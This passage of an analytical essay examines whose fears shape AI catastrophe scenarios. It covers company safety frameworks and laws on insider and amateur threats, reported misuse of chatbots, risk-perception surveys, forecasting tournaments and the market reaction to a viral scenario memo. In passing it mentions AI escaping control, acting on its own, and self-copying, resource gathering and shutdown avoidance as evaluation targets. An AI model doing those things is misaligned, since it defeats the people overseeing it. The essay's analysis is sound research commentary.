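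| OpenAI | Novices, experts, terrorists, professional hackers | Yes | Malicious insiders, especially once a model is extremely capable |
| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources, hackers, some states | Yes | Thieves, while existing controls are thought to cover misuse |
| EU code | People who could now build weapons more easily | Yes | Insiders, as a security risk |
| SB 53 | Anyone who gets expert help with a weapon | Yes | The developer, through protection for whistleblowers |

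The Californian definition oddly excludes any cyberattack in which a gang closely supervises the AI, however much damage the attack does. It also excludes a cyberattack that the developer's own chief executive orders and supervises, because the model has not escaped anybody's control.

### Why amateurs qualify so easily

OpenAI is unusually clear about how it chooses which dangers to track. Each must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger is net new if the same type of attacker could not have caused the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.

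This requirement favours threats from amateurs. A state with a biological weapons programme could already make a weapon in 2021, so the threat it poses qualifies only if AI makes the weapon much cheaper or more destructive. The threat from an amateur who couldn't have made one then qualifies if AI makes it possible. The requirement that threats be measurable has a similar effect. A company can test whether its model helps a beginner in the laboratory, but testing a model can't show whether its owner wants to seize power. Slow harms, such as workers losing their bargaining power, would probably fail the last requirement.

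The amateur attacker could therefore be on the list whatever OpenAI's staff personally feared, though their social position might still have influenced the criteria. A trade union writing its own framework, for example, might have started with the harms that ordinary people would find hardest to resist.

### Insiders, leaders and governments

Anthropic comes closest to naming a company's leaders as a threat. It recommends controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO" once AI can automate research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic counts the speed-up as dramatic if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase.

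The passage about the chief executive is part of the recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders. This could catch a rogue engineer but might do less about a rogue chief executive, who has to approve the company's risk reports along with one other officer. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on releases, though the board can reverse it.

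Most attention to insiders concerns theft. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its main security standard had to stop. It argued that an amateur was more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the model than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal it. This is a good argument about amateurs. But Anthropic made the change eight days before it first applied the standard, so a suspicious reader could conclude that it had made the standard easier to meet.

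In April 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind recommended stronger protection against theft by insiders. It still considers background checks and access restrictions enough to stop employees from misusing its models for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation.

OpenAI's framework requires protection against internal as well as external attackers once a model reaches "Critical", the framework's highest danger level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach that level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the extra safety work was meant to stop both malicious users and the model acting on its own.

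The laws do a little more about the danger from companies themselves. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protection against insiders among the security measures in the European code. A summary published by CalMatters describes a channel in the California bill through which employees can anonymously report that their company's activities pose a catastrophic danger, so the bill at least allows for the possibility that the company is the threat.

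AI laws place fewer limits on governments. According to a California Legislature committee analysis, SB 53 exempts lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. American states have little power to regulate federal activity, and EU treaties leave national security to each member country. These legal limits alone may explain the exemptions, so the exemptions don't necessarily show that lawmakers were protecting their own side.

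None of the three company frameworks lists employers as threat actors. An employer who uses AI to monitor or dismiss workers is unlikely to cause 50 deaths in a single incident. The AI Act covers such employers elsewhere, through stricter rules on systems that help to hire, manage or dismiss people.

### Where the amateur came from

The amateur with a biological weapon is older than the chatbots. In the 2000s, people began to worry that synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer, would let terrorists or hobbyists create dangerous germs. Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris, three social scientists at King's College London, replied in a 2014 paper called *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*. They identified five "myths", which come down to the following:

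1. Synthetic biology is removing the need for skill.
2. Amateur biologists could provide terrorists with knowledge and equipment.
3. Cheaper DNA makes dangerous agents easy to obtain.
4. Terrorists could design radically new germs.
5. Terrorists want biological weapons that would kill very large numbers of people.

They objected mainly that these stories leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing a job, often beside someone experienced. Information and materials are easier to pass on than this skill, so a terrorist could have both and still fail.

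The historical cases mostly support them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could be tried. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider with years of experience.

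Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris also argued that the myths helped present synthetic biology as a promising field in need of governance. Critics now make much the same point about AI companies that warn about their own products. The three researchers are social scientists who study how laboratories work, so they might be expected to notice that the myths left out practical skill. A reader who suspects them of bias can check their argument against the historical cases.

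The usual reply is that AI could be the teacher a beginner lacks, since a chatbot might explain what went wrong when a manual can't. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly describes a dangerous model as one whose help resembles talking to an expert and lets a novice solve problems. In June 2025, the company expected its next models to give novices such help unless it added safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

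The evidence from 2025 is mixed. On a test of practical questions about virology, one of OpenAI's models outscored most of the specialists who took it. But in a randomised trial with 153 novices that summer, those with AI were no more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks than those with only the internet. Between 5 and 7 per cent of each group finished. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks, though the difference could have been due to chance.

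Tacit knowledge therefore still seemed to matter in mid-2025, even when a model could answer an expert's questions. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a fairly large benefit from AI. Today's models are also much more capable than the ones those novices used, so the result is not reassuring about 2026.

### The attackers companies have caught

Companies also publish reports about the people they catch misusing their models. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and blackmail them. The same report described North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies, and someone with little apparent skill who sold ransomware that Claude had helped to write. In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work of attacking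 about 30 targets.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. They included scammers, hackers, people running covert influence campaigns, and authoritarian governments trying to control their populations. Its February 2026 report again covered scams and influence campaigns, including activity by a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes recent incidents of ransomware, attacks through software suppliers, disruption of infrastructure and state-backed hacking.

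Some of these people match the attackers described in the frameworks well. The ransomware seller fits the description of a novice who gets a missing skill from AI, except that the skill was programming, which an AI can do by itself. Hostile states also appear in both groups.

Other kinds of misuse appear in company reports but have no threshold of their own in the main safety policies. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although they feature in the company's best-known misuse cases. Anthropic deals with many other harms through its rules for users. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework in 2025, arguing that the problem needed solutions across society and did not meet the framework's criteria, yet influence campaigns are common in its misuse reports. OpenAI has since included manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators, which suggests that a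 law can change a company's list of dangers.

Nobody in these cases was making a biological weapon, but lone attackers do consult chatbots. According to the police, the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He was a serving American special forces soldier, not a novice.

The misuse reports are a biased sample for comparison. A company can't see how people use a downloaded model, such as the technician's, and it chooses which cases to publish. Its own executives are unlikely to appear in its reports. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so a Chinese official breaks the rules just by using them, while an American official who does similar work may be a paying customer.

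### How much rarity explains

The imagined attackers should differ somewhat from the documented ones, because the frameworks are about disasters and most misuse is much smaller. If all 17 blackmailed organisations had paid $500,000, the criminal would have made $8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the damage needed to meet California's definition. It is therefore reasonable to leave ordinary fraud out of a catastrophe framework.

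Very severe events are also rare. If the chance of a mass-casualty attack is 2 per cent a year, there is a 94 per cent chance that three years will pass without one. Three years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the danger isn't real. OpenAI is right to allow for safeguards against harms that have never happened.

But without records, the choice of attacker depends more on who makes it. In a report on its Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind says it drew its scenarios from published research, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of its own staff. It calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data".

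Rarity is a better explanation for missing disasters than for missing attempts. Suppose that one attempt in 100 succeeds. A 2 per cent yearly chance of success then implies about two attempts a year, or six in three years. If attempts happen independently, the chance of seeing none at all is

e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025

or about one in 400. If companies detect and publish only one attempt in six, however, they would report one on average, and the chance of an empty record rises to 37 per cent. An auditor therefore needs to know how many serious attempts the companies block, and how many they would miss.

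Google DeepMind can strengthen or weaken its safeguards based on the record of past misuse. This makes sense if the company counts attempts, but if it counts only disasters, a few years without one would be a poor reason to weaken safeguards.

Rarity also doesn't explain why company leaders get so little attention. There is no known case of a chief executive using AI to seize a country, or of an amateur using it to start a pandemic. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes how the first could happen, much as the frameworks do for the second. A company can recruit volunteers to play the amateur and count how many succeed, but it can't run a trial on its own chief executive. This difference is a reason to use another safeguard for leaders, such as outsiders with the power to overrule the chief executive, rather than to leave leaders out.

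## Whether fears follow social position: surveys and experiments

With a survey, researchers can ask people in very different social positions the same question, which they can't do with a handful of published scenarios or safety policies. Surveys about other dangers suggest that white men are, on average, less fearful than everyone else, although critics often describe the fear of extinction by AI as an anxiety of white men.

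### The white male effect

Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, analysed a telephone survey of 1,512 Americans. People rated the health risks from 25 hazards, including nuclear waste, alcohol and suntanning, from 1 (almost none) to 4 (high). White men saw less risk than white women in all 25, and less than non-white men in most of them. Non-white men and women differed clearly on only one hazard, stress. Biology would affect them too, so it can't explain much of the gap between white men and white women. (The survey had only 214 non-white respondents, though, so it could have missed small differences between them.)

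A minority of white men produced the whole effect. Flynn and colleagues removed the white men with the lowest scores, one by one, until the rest had the same average as everyone else. They had to remove 246 of the 616 white men, or 40 per cent. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane and colleagues, 2000) gives the share as 30 per cent. The 246 men differed from the other respondents in several ways.

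| | The 246 white men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| College or postgraduate degree | 43% | 26% |
| Household income above $50,000 | 32% | 21% |
| Politically conservative | 48% | 33% |
| Trust government and industry to manage technological risks | 48% | 31% |
| Trust the experts who build and run nuclear plants | 63% | 40% |

Flynn and colleagues suggest that white men may see less risk in the world because they create, control and benefit from so much of it, but their data couldn't test this. The gap in perceived risk between white men and other people barely shrank when they controlled for income, education and politics.

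In *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005) tested a different explanation on 1,800 people. They asked about environmental dangers, guns and abortion, and placed each person on two scales, one from individualism to solidarity and the other from equality to hierarchy. Race and sex affected people's fears only in combination with these outlooks. The most sceptical white men were individualists who favoured hierarchy, and they doubted dangers blamed on activities that gave them status. A man respected for running a factory, for example, has a reason to doubt that factories are dangerous. In a later version of the paper, *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), the researchers called this tendency identity-protective cognition.

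Other findings also point to social position more than to being white and male. Kahan and colleagues cite a study in which Taiwanese-American men rated health and technology risks as low as white men did. *Gender and life-stage dependent reactions to the risk of radioactive contamination*, a Swedish study, cites research that found no significant difference between men and women, a result the researchers linked to social equality.

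Anyone who calls extinction fear a white male anxiety therefore has to explain why white men would fear this danger more than other people do, when they fear most dangers less. Pointing out that most AI safety researchers are men isn't enough, because most computer scientists are men too. The unworried white men in the American surveys tended to be conservative and to trust experts, whereas effective altruists mostly lean left, and many accuse AI companies of recklessness.

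The critics could still be partly right, because their claim is about how people rank the dangers, and the surveys measured how high people rated each one. Suppose a woman rates discrimination by AI at 4 and extinction at 3, while a man rates them at 1 and 2. He fears both less than she does, but he fears extinction more than discrimination. If white men underrate discrimination because they seldom suffer it, extinction could dominate their scenarios even if they fear it no more than other people do.

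The theory of Kahan and colleagues predicts that people whose standing depends on AI will doubt that it is dangerous, as Huang does, and that people who dislike technology companies will find the dangers easy to believe. The theory fits less well with AI researchers who warn about their own work. A defender of the theory could say that these researchers' warnings win them respect among their friends, but then the theory would need to specify in advance whose respect counts.

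### What the public fears

Men are also more relaxed than women about AI. In a 2025 report by the Pew Research Center, 22 per cent of American men thought AI would have a positive effect on the country, compared with 12 per cent of women. The gap was wider among AI experts. Both men and women in the general public were much gloomier than the experts, a difference described as "night and day" in Wiblin's interview with Pew's Eileen Yam. These findings contradict the idea that a frightened industry is trying to alarm a calm public.

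Most of the public's fears differ from those in the best-known scenarios. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 for its first Public Record. Losing jobs to AI was the most common fear in every state and worried 64 per cent of respondents overall, while 56 per cent feared that people would come to depend on AI for their thinking. According to 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, respondents chose from a list of 20 harms and picked crime, surveillance and terrorism far more often than AI acting on its own.

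People can easily tick a listed danger they had never thought about, so these figures probably overstate how much people worry in daily life. But this should affect all 20 harms, so it wouldn't explain why runaway AI came so far behind crime.

Occupation matters, but not as a simple theory of self-interest would predict. *Anthropic Survey Reveals Public's AI Hopes and Fears* (Zhang, 2026) reports that people with postgraduate degrees worried more than others about jobs. Seventy per cent of people who never used AI had this worry, compared with 54 per cent of daily users. Yet in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a survey of people who use its chatbot Claude, those whose work had sped up the most were more worried about losing their jobs. The two results are compatible, because people who distrust AI may avoid it, while users may become uneasy as they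 watch it do their work.

Among the 81,000 users, those who were early in their careers or had jobs where AI could do much of the work also worried more. People in the highest-paid and lowest-paid occupations reported the largest productivity gains, so if larger gains go with more worry, fears could be higher at both ends of the pay scale. But the respondents were Claude users who chose to take part. People who had already lost their jobs to AI could be overrepresented because they were keen to talk about it, or underrepresented because they had cancelled their subscriptions.

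People can also fear for others. Quinnipiac University's national poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected AI to destroy jobs but that workers did not expect to lose their own. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that sentiment was still more negative than positive by October 2026, at 42 out of 100 on an index based on over 7,300 adults. Respondents expected AI to help the economy more than employment.

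Country seems to matter more than most of these differences. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, compared with 19 per cent of Indians and 16 per cent of South Koreans. National wealth can't explain this, because South Korea is rich and India is not. American authors may therefore be writing for an unusually worried audience, and South Korean readers might find the same story strange simply because they are less worried about AI.

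### What AI researchers say worries them most

Karanam, of University College London (UCL), and her colleagues hand-sorted nearly 4,000 answers from AI researchers in more than 90 countries to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent were about existential risk, which was not among the ten most common worries.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
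| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Respondents from academia and industry mentioned existential risk about equally often. This is some evidence against both the view that companies spread the fear to sell their products and the view that they suppress it. It isn't decisive, because "industry" covers far more than the few companies that build the leading models, and the two effects could cancel out.

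Karanam calls the results a corrective to media hype about extinction, and they do show that extinction isn't what most researchers think of first. But in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked for probabilities, at least 38 per cent of respondents gave a 10 per cent chance or more to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Both surveys can be right, because someone who gives extinction a one-in-ten chance might still answer "misinformation", which is already a problem. Karanam's figure for existential risk would also rise to about 8 per cent if it included alignment, control and disempowerment, or slightly less if some answers fell under several headings.

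Karanam's categories also affect who gets the blame. She defines malicious use as harm by "members of the public or criminals", but the answer she quotes as an example blames "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations". Anyone who read only the definition would think this researcher feared criminals, not armed forces or corporations. Sorting thousands of answers involves many such decisions, and Karanam acknowledges that the team's judgement shaped the categories. She prints an example beside each definition, which lets readers find the mismatch.

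### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and the public mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 per cent of staff and 39 per cent of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then.

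Yet the two groups seemed to reason similarly about what would follow if AI could do more work. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups disagreed mainly about what AI would be able to do.

If this holds for scenarios, an author's position may affect their assumptions more than their reasoning from them. A programmer at Anthropic and a bus driver in Ohio might write the same story about mass unemployment if someone first told them how capable AI would be in 2030. Two authors who disagree about whether a disaster is plausible could then save time by comparing how capable each assumed AI would be.

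The two groups were surveyed somewhat differently. According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults answered through an opt-in online panel, while 1,334 staff answered an internal poll. The public could answer "don't know", and 12 to 21 per cent did, depending on the question. The analysis excluded those answers. Staff could only skip a question. The gap between 39 and 91 per cent is too large for these differences to explain, and when the pollsters asked a new sample of the public in September, the public figure had risen from 39 to 44 per cent.

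Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap to different experiences of AI. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26 per cent said it cut the time for a task by three-quarters or more, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic staff. But people who expect great things from AI are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and employees with shares have a reason to hope the company's products will change the world. Surveying new recruits on their first day and again a year later would separate these explanations fairly well. If recruits arrive with the same expectations as their colleagues, experience inside the company can't be the main cause.

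### Different groups write about the same future

The surveys measure what people fear, but writing a scenario also means turning a fear into a story. Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger have come closest to testing how social position affects that step. For their 2023 study of AI and the news, they asked 119 news consumers, technology developers and content producers to each write a scenario about the harm that generative AI might do. They then compared which harms appeared in each group's scenarios and which were missing.

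This is a better test than comparing Aschenbrenner with Kulveit, because nobody chose the participants for what they had already written. All three groups also know something about the news, though from different positions, so the developers' technical knowledge gives them less of an advantage than it would in a story about engineered viruses.

The groups were small, however, with about 40 people each if they were equal in size. If a harm appeared in 30 per cent of one group's stories, it would have to appear in roughly 50 per cent of another's for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The researchers identified 50 kinds of harm, which makes 150 comparisons across three pairs of groups. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, seven or eight would look significant by chance. A single striking difference, such as developers forgetting about journalists' jobs, would therefore need confirmation from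 a second study.

The same three researchers later asked 106 Americans to write stories about personal chatbots, and found that the stories varied with both the writers' demographics and their attitudes towards AI. If women write darker stories because they trust AI less, for example, their social position may still be the original cause, but controlling for trust would hide the effect of position.

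*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which groups of stakeholders differed significantly in the risks they identified and how they rated them. Its own study used short stories by GPT-4 about political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news. Members of the public proposed and rated remedies, and the four authors, whose fields include law, journalism and AI, estimated what each remedy would cost, with only moderate agreement. A computer then searched for the best set of policies, and its choice changed substantially depending on how much weight the public's opinion received. The same story can therefore lead to different policies, depending on whose opinions are given more weight.

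No one in these studies was asked to imagine a catastrophe. The results support the claim that people in different social positions imagine different everyday harms, but they don't show that a trade unionist and an AI researcher would write catastrophe scenarios with different villains.

### What happened when opposed groups argued

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. For four months, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and 89 experts made predictions about catastrophes and debated them, with incentives to persuade each other. At the end, the AI experts still thought extinction by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

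The institute then brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports what happened.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters or sceptics | AI experts or worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament: AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Tournament: AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |
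| Later discussion, before: existential catastrophe from AI | 0.1% | 25% |
| Later discussion, after: existential catastrophe from AI | 0.12% | 20% |

The worried group moved by five percentage points, and the gap between them and the sceptics shrank by about a fifth. But the worried group still thought a catastrophe was more than 160 times as likely as the sceptics did. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would change their minds before 2030. The best question was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap.

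The two groups were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years was 30 per cent, and the worried group's was 40 per cent. Most of the sceptics therefore took the danger seriously, but they expected change to come slowly enough for people to respond. Reading the same articles for eight weeks can't settle whether they are right about that.

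The institute grouped people by expertise or opinion, so neither exercise was designed to test the effect of social position. But the results make it less likely that the two sides disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments. If that were the reason, they should have moved closer together once they heard them.

Events seem to have changed superforecasters' timelines more than arguments did. In the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 21 per cent chance by 2050. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June 2026, reports a newer panel's forecasts of when AI would beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. The questions and participants were different, so the forecasts aren't strictly comparable, but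 superforecasters no longer stand out for expecting powerful AI to arrive late. This doesn't show that they now fear extinction more, because someone can expect powerful AI sooner and still think extinction unlikely.

### Whose forecasts have been right

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and expecting whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have worked well.

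The company leaders erred in the direction that suited them, as a critic would expect. But the superforecasters, who had little to gain either way, were further off. A stake in the answer is a reason to check a forecast, but forecasters without one aren't necessarily accurate.

Mathematics is the most striking example. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an early investor in Anthropic, had predicted this kind of progress. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, had called the prediction "pure fantasy".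 Schmidt's forecast was much closer, even though he had much more money at stake than Marcus.

Todd also has a stake in finding that fast forecasts did best, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He chose which forecasts to score, though he included his own misses. For example, he had predicted that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. Forecasters look more accurate in a different selection. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. But the same forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

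Anyone who always predicts rapid progress will also look accurate over eighteen months of rapid progress. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year, but it did not. Company leaders have been accurate about AI during a boom, and their record might look worse over a longer period that included a slowdown.

Someone's record of forecasting AI progress may also be a poor guide to how well they forecast catastrophe. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked its tournament in 2025, it found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But the most accurate short-term forecasters did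 not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk.

Most of the forecasts that Todd scored concern test scores, revenue and dates. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up, while most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. An author's nationality or politics seems more likely to affect a prediction about what China's government will do than one about how much computing power a model will need. Kokotajlo's technical record is a good reason to take the dates in *AI 2027* seriously, but a much weaker reason to accept its choice of thief or rescuers.

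## What scenarios do once they are published

A published scenario can get attention, change what people believe, or change what they do. These effects don't always go together. An investor who thinks a story is nonsense may still sell shares because other investors might believe it, and someone who is convinced of a danger may do nothing about it.

### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small American firm, published an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The main part, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has just reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, has fallen 38 per cent from its peak in October 2026. The preface calls this "a scenario, not a prediction".

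The crisis happens because AI succeeds:

1. AI gets better and cheaper, so companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI.
2. Those workers take worse-paid jobs or find none, and spend less. People who still have good jobs also cut back, in case they are next.
3. Companies that sell to them earn less, and replace more of their own staff to protect their profits.
4. The money they spend on AI helps to make it better, and the loop starts again.

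In the memo's scenario, companies spend more on AI even as they cut their total costs. In an ordinary recession they would cut investment, which might slow the AI down. In the memo's example, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its total costs fall by $15 million while its AI spending quadruples. The trouble then spreads to finance, as software companies default on their loans and professionals struggle to pay their mortgages.

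The firm's founder, James van Geelen, is a former paramedic who had been warning of a white-collar recession since at least April 2025, according to *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Alap Shah, who suggested the idea, is an AI entrepreneur and investor.

The memo mostly describes losses to people whom investors know. A product manager at Salesforce goes from $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. House prices fall in San Francisco, Seattle and Austin. The memo gives much less space to the existing drivers, whose pay drops when the professionals arrive. Unlike *AI 2027*, it covers what cheap AI would do to India, but it describes cancelled contracts and an 18 per cent fall in the rupee, not what happens to the programmers.

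Citrini Research's reason for this emphasis is that the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, so their losses would do the most damage to demand. This focus suits advice to investors, but a government planning relief for the unemployed would need to know more about the drivers.

### The fall in share prices

On the Monday after publication, the S&P 500 fell 1 per cent and the Dow Jones index 1.7 per cent. Companies the memo described as victims did worse, with American Express losing 7.2 per cent and the delivery company DoorDash 6.6 per cent, according to The Daily Upside's *Fears of a Hypothetical 2028 Trigger AI Anxiety*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

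The falls in stocks that day had many other causes. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) explains them without mentioning Citrini, and Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* also points to other causes.

| News | What it might explain |
|---|---|
| President Trump raised a new tariff from 10 to 15 per cent | The fall in the whole market |
| Anthropic released a tool that finds security flaws in software | CrowdStrike, down 9.8 per cent |
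| Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old computer language | IBM, down 13 per cent |
| The lender Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals | The investment firm KKR, down 8.9 per cent |
| A snowstorm cancelled thousands of flights | United Airlines, down 5.2 per cent |

Trump announced the tariff on Saturday and the memo came out on Sunday, so investors could have known about both before trading began, and the timing doesn't help much to separate their effects. Sosnick (2026) noted with some surprise in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* that the S&P 500 still opened roughly flat and briefly rose.

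The falls at American Express and DoorDash are better evidence of the memo's effect, because a tariff on imports wouldn't obviously hit a food delivery app so hard. But for weeks, investors had been selling shares in companies that AI might hurt. The advertising software company AppLovin had already lost more than a third of its value that year. A fairer test would compare DoorDash with similar companies that the memo didn't name. If those companies' shares fell just as far, the memo probably added little to the existing sell-off.

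On Tuesday the S&P 500 rose 0.8 per cent. Rennison (2026), in *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*, calls Monday's decline modest and describes the memo as one factor that people cited for it. The memo drew millions of views and probably caused some selling, but the rebound suggests that few investors changed their minds about 2028 for long.

### The reply from Citadel Securities

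Within days Citadel Securities, one of the largest firms that trade shares with other investors, published a rebuttal by Frank Flight. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports four main arguments:

1. Advertised jobs for software engineers were up 11 per cent on the year before, and daily use of AI at work was stable.
2. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, however fast the technology itself improves.
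3. Replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power. If that made computing dearer than people, companies would stop replacing them.
4. Higher productivity lowers prices and raises profits, and somebody spends, invests or pays tax on those profits. Demand would collapse only if wages collapsed and the owners of capital spent nothing.

The first argument is weaker than it looks, because figures from the start of 2026 can't refute Citrini's fictional headlines about falling job advertisements, which are dated late 2026. The figures do count against the memo's claim that the layoffs had already begun.

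The fourth is about a real gap in the loop. Machines buy nothing, as Citrini points out, but their owners do. The company that cut $30 million from its wage bill shows the difference this makes. If its workers would have spent 90 per cent of that money, and the people who now receive it spend or invest 60 per cent, total spending falls by $9 million, not $27 million. The loop is therefore weaker than Citrini implies. But it requires only that owners spend less than the workers did, whereas Citadel claims they must spend nothing. Falling prices could make up some of the difference in spending.

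Lichtenberg also reports a defence of the memo based on British history. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named "Engels' pause". This is better evidence that workers could gain little for decades than that a crash could come within two years.

Other critics had worries of their own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in *The Blog Post That Rattled Wall Street*, thought that AI this capable would soon become superintelligent, which would make the economics irrelevant. The economist Marco Annunziata thought investors were really afraid that AI would pay off too slowly.

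The authors' positions don't explain the disagreement very well. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* says Shah used to work for Citadel, the hedge fund with the same founder as Citadel Securities. Firms that trade shares can also earn more when nervous customers trade more, so a calming report wasn't obviously in Citadel Securities' interest. An auditor would still want to know what both sides owned, or had bet against, that weekend.

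### Who in government read *AI 2027*

US Vice President JD Vance is the best-documented reader of *AI 2027* among government officials. Rodriguez and Cox name him among its millions of readers. Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* interviewed Kokotajlo about the scenario in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Soon afterwards, he interviewed Vance in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, and Vance said he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether America might have to pause AI development, Vance didn't rule it out, but he worried that China would carry on.

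Some people who wanted a pause thought the interview showed that the scenario had failed, because Vance still saw AI as a race. Others were delighted that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. Both reactions assume that *AI 2027* influenced his answer, which the interview can't show. American officials had been worrying about competition with China for over a decade, so he might have said the same thing without reading it.

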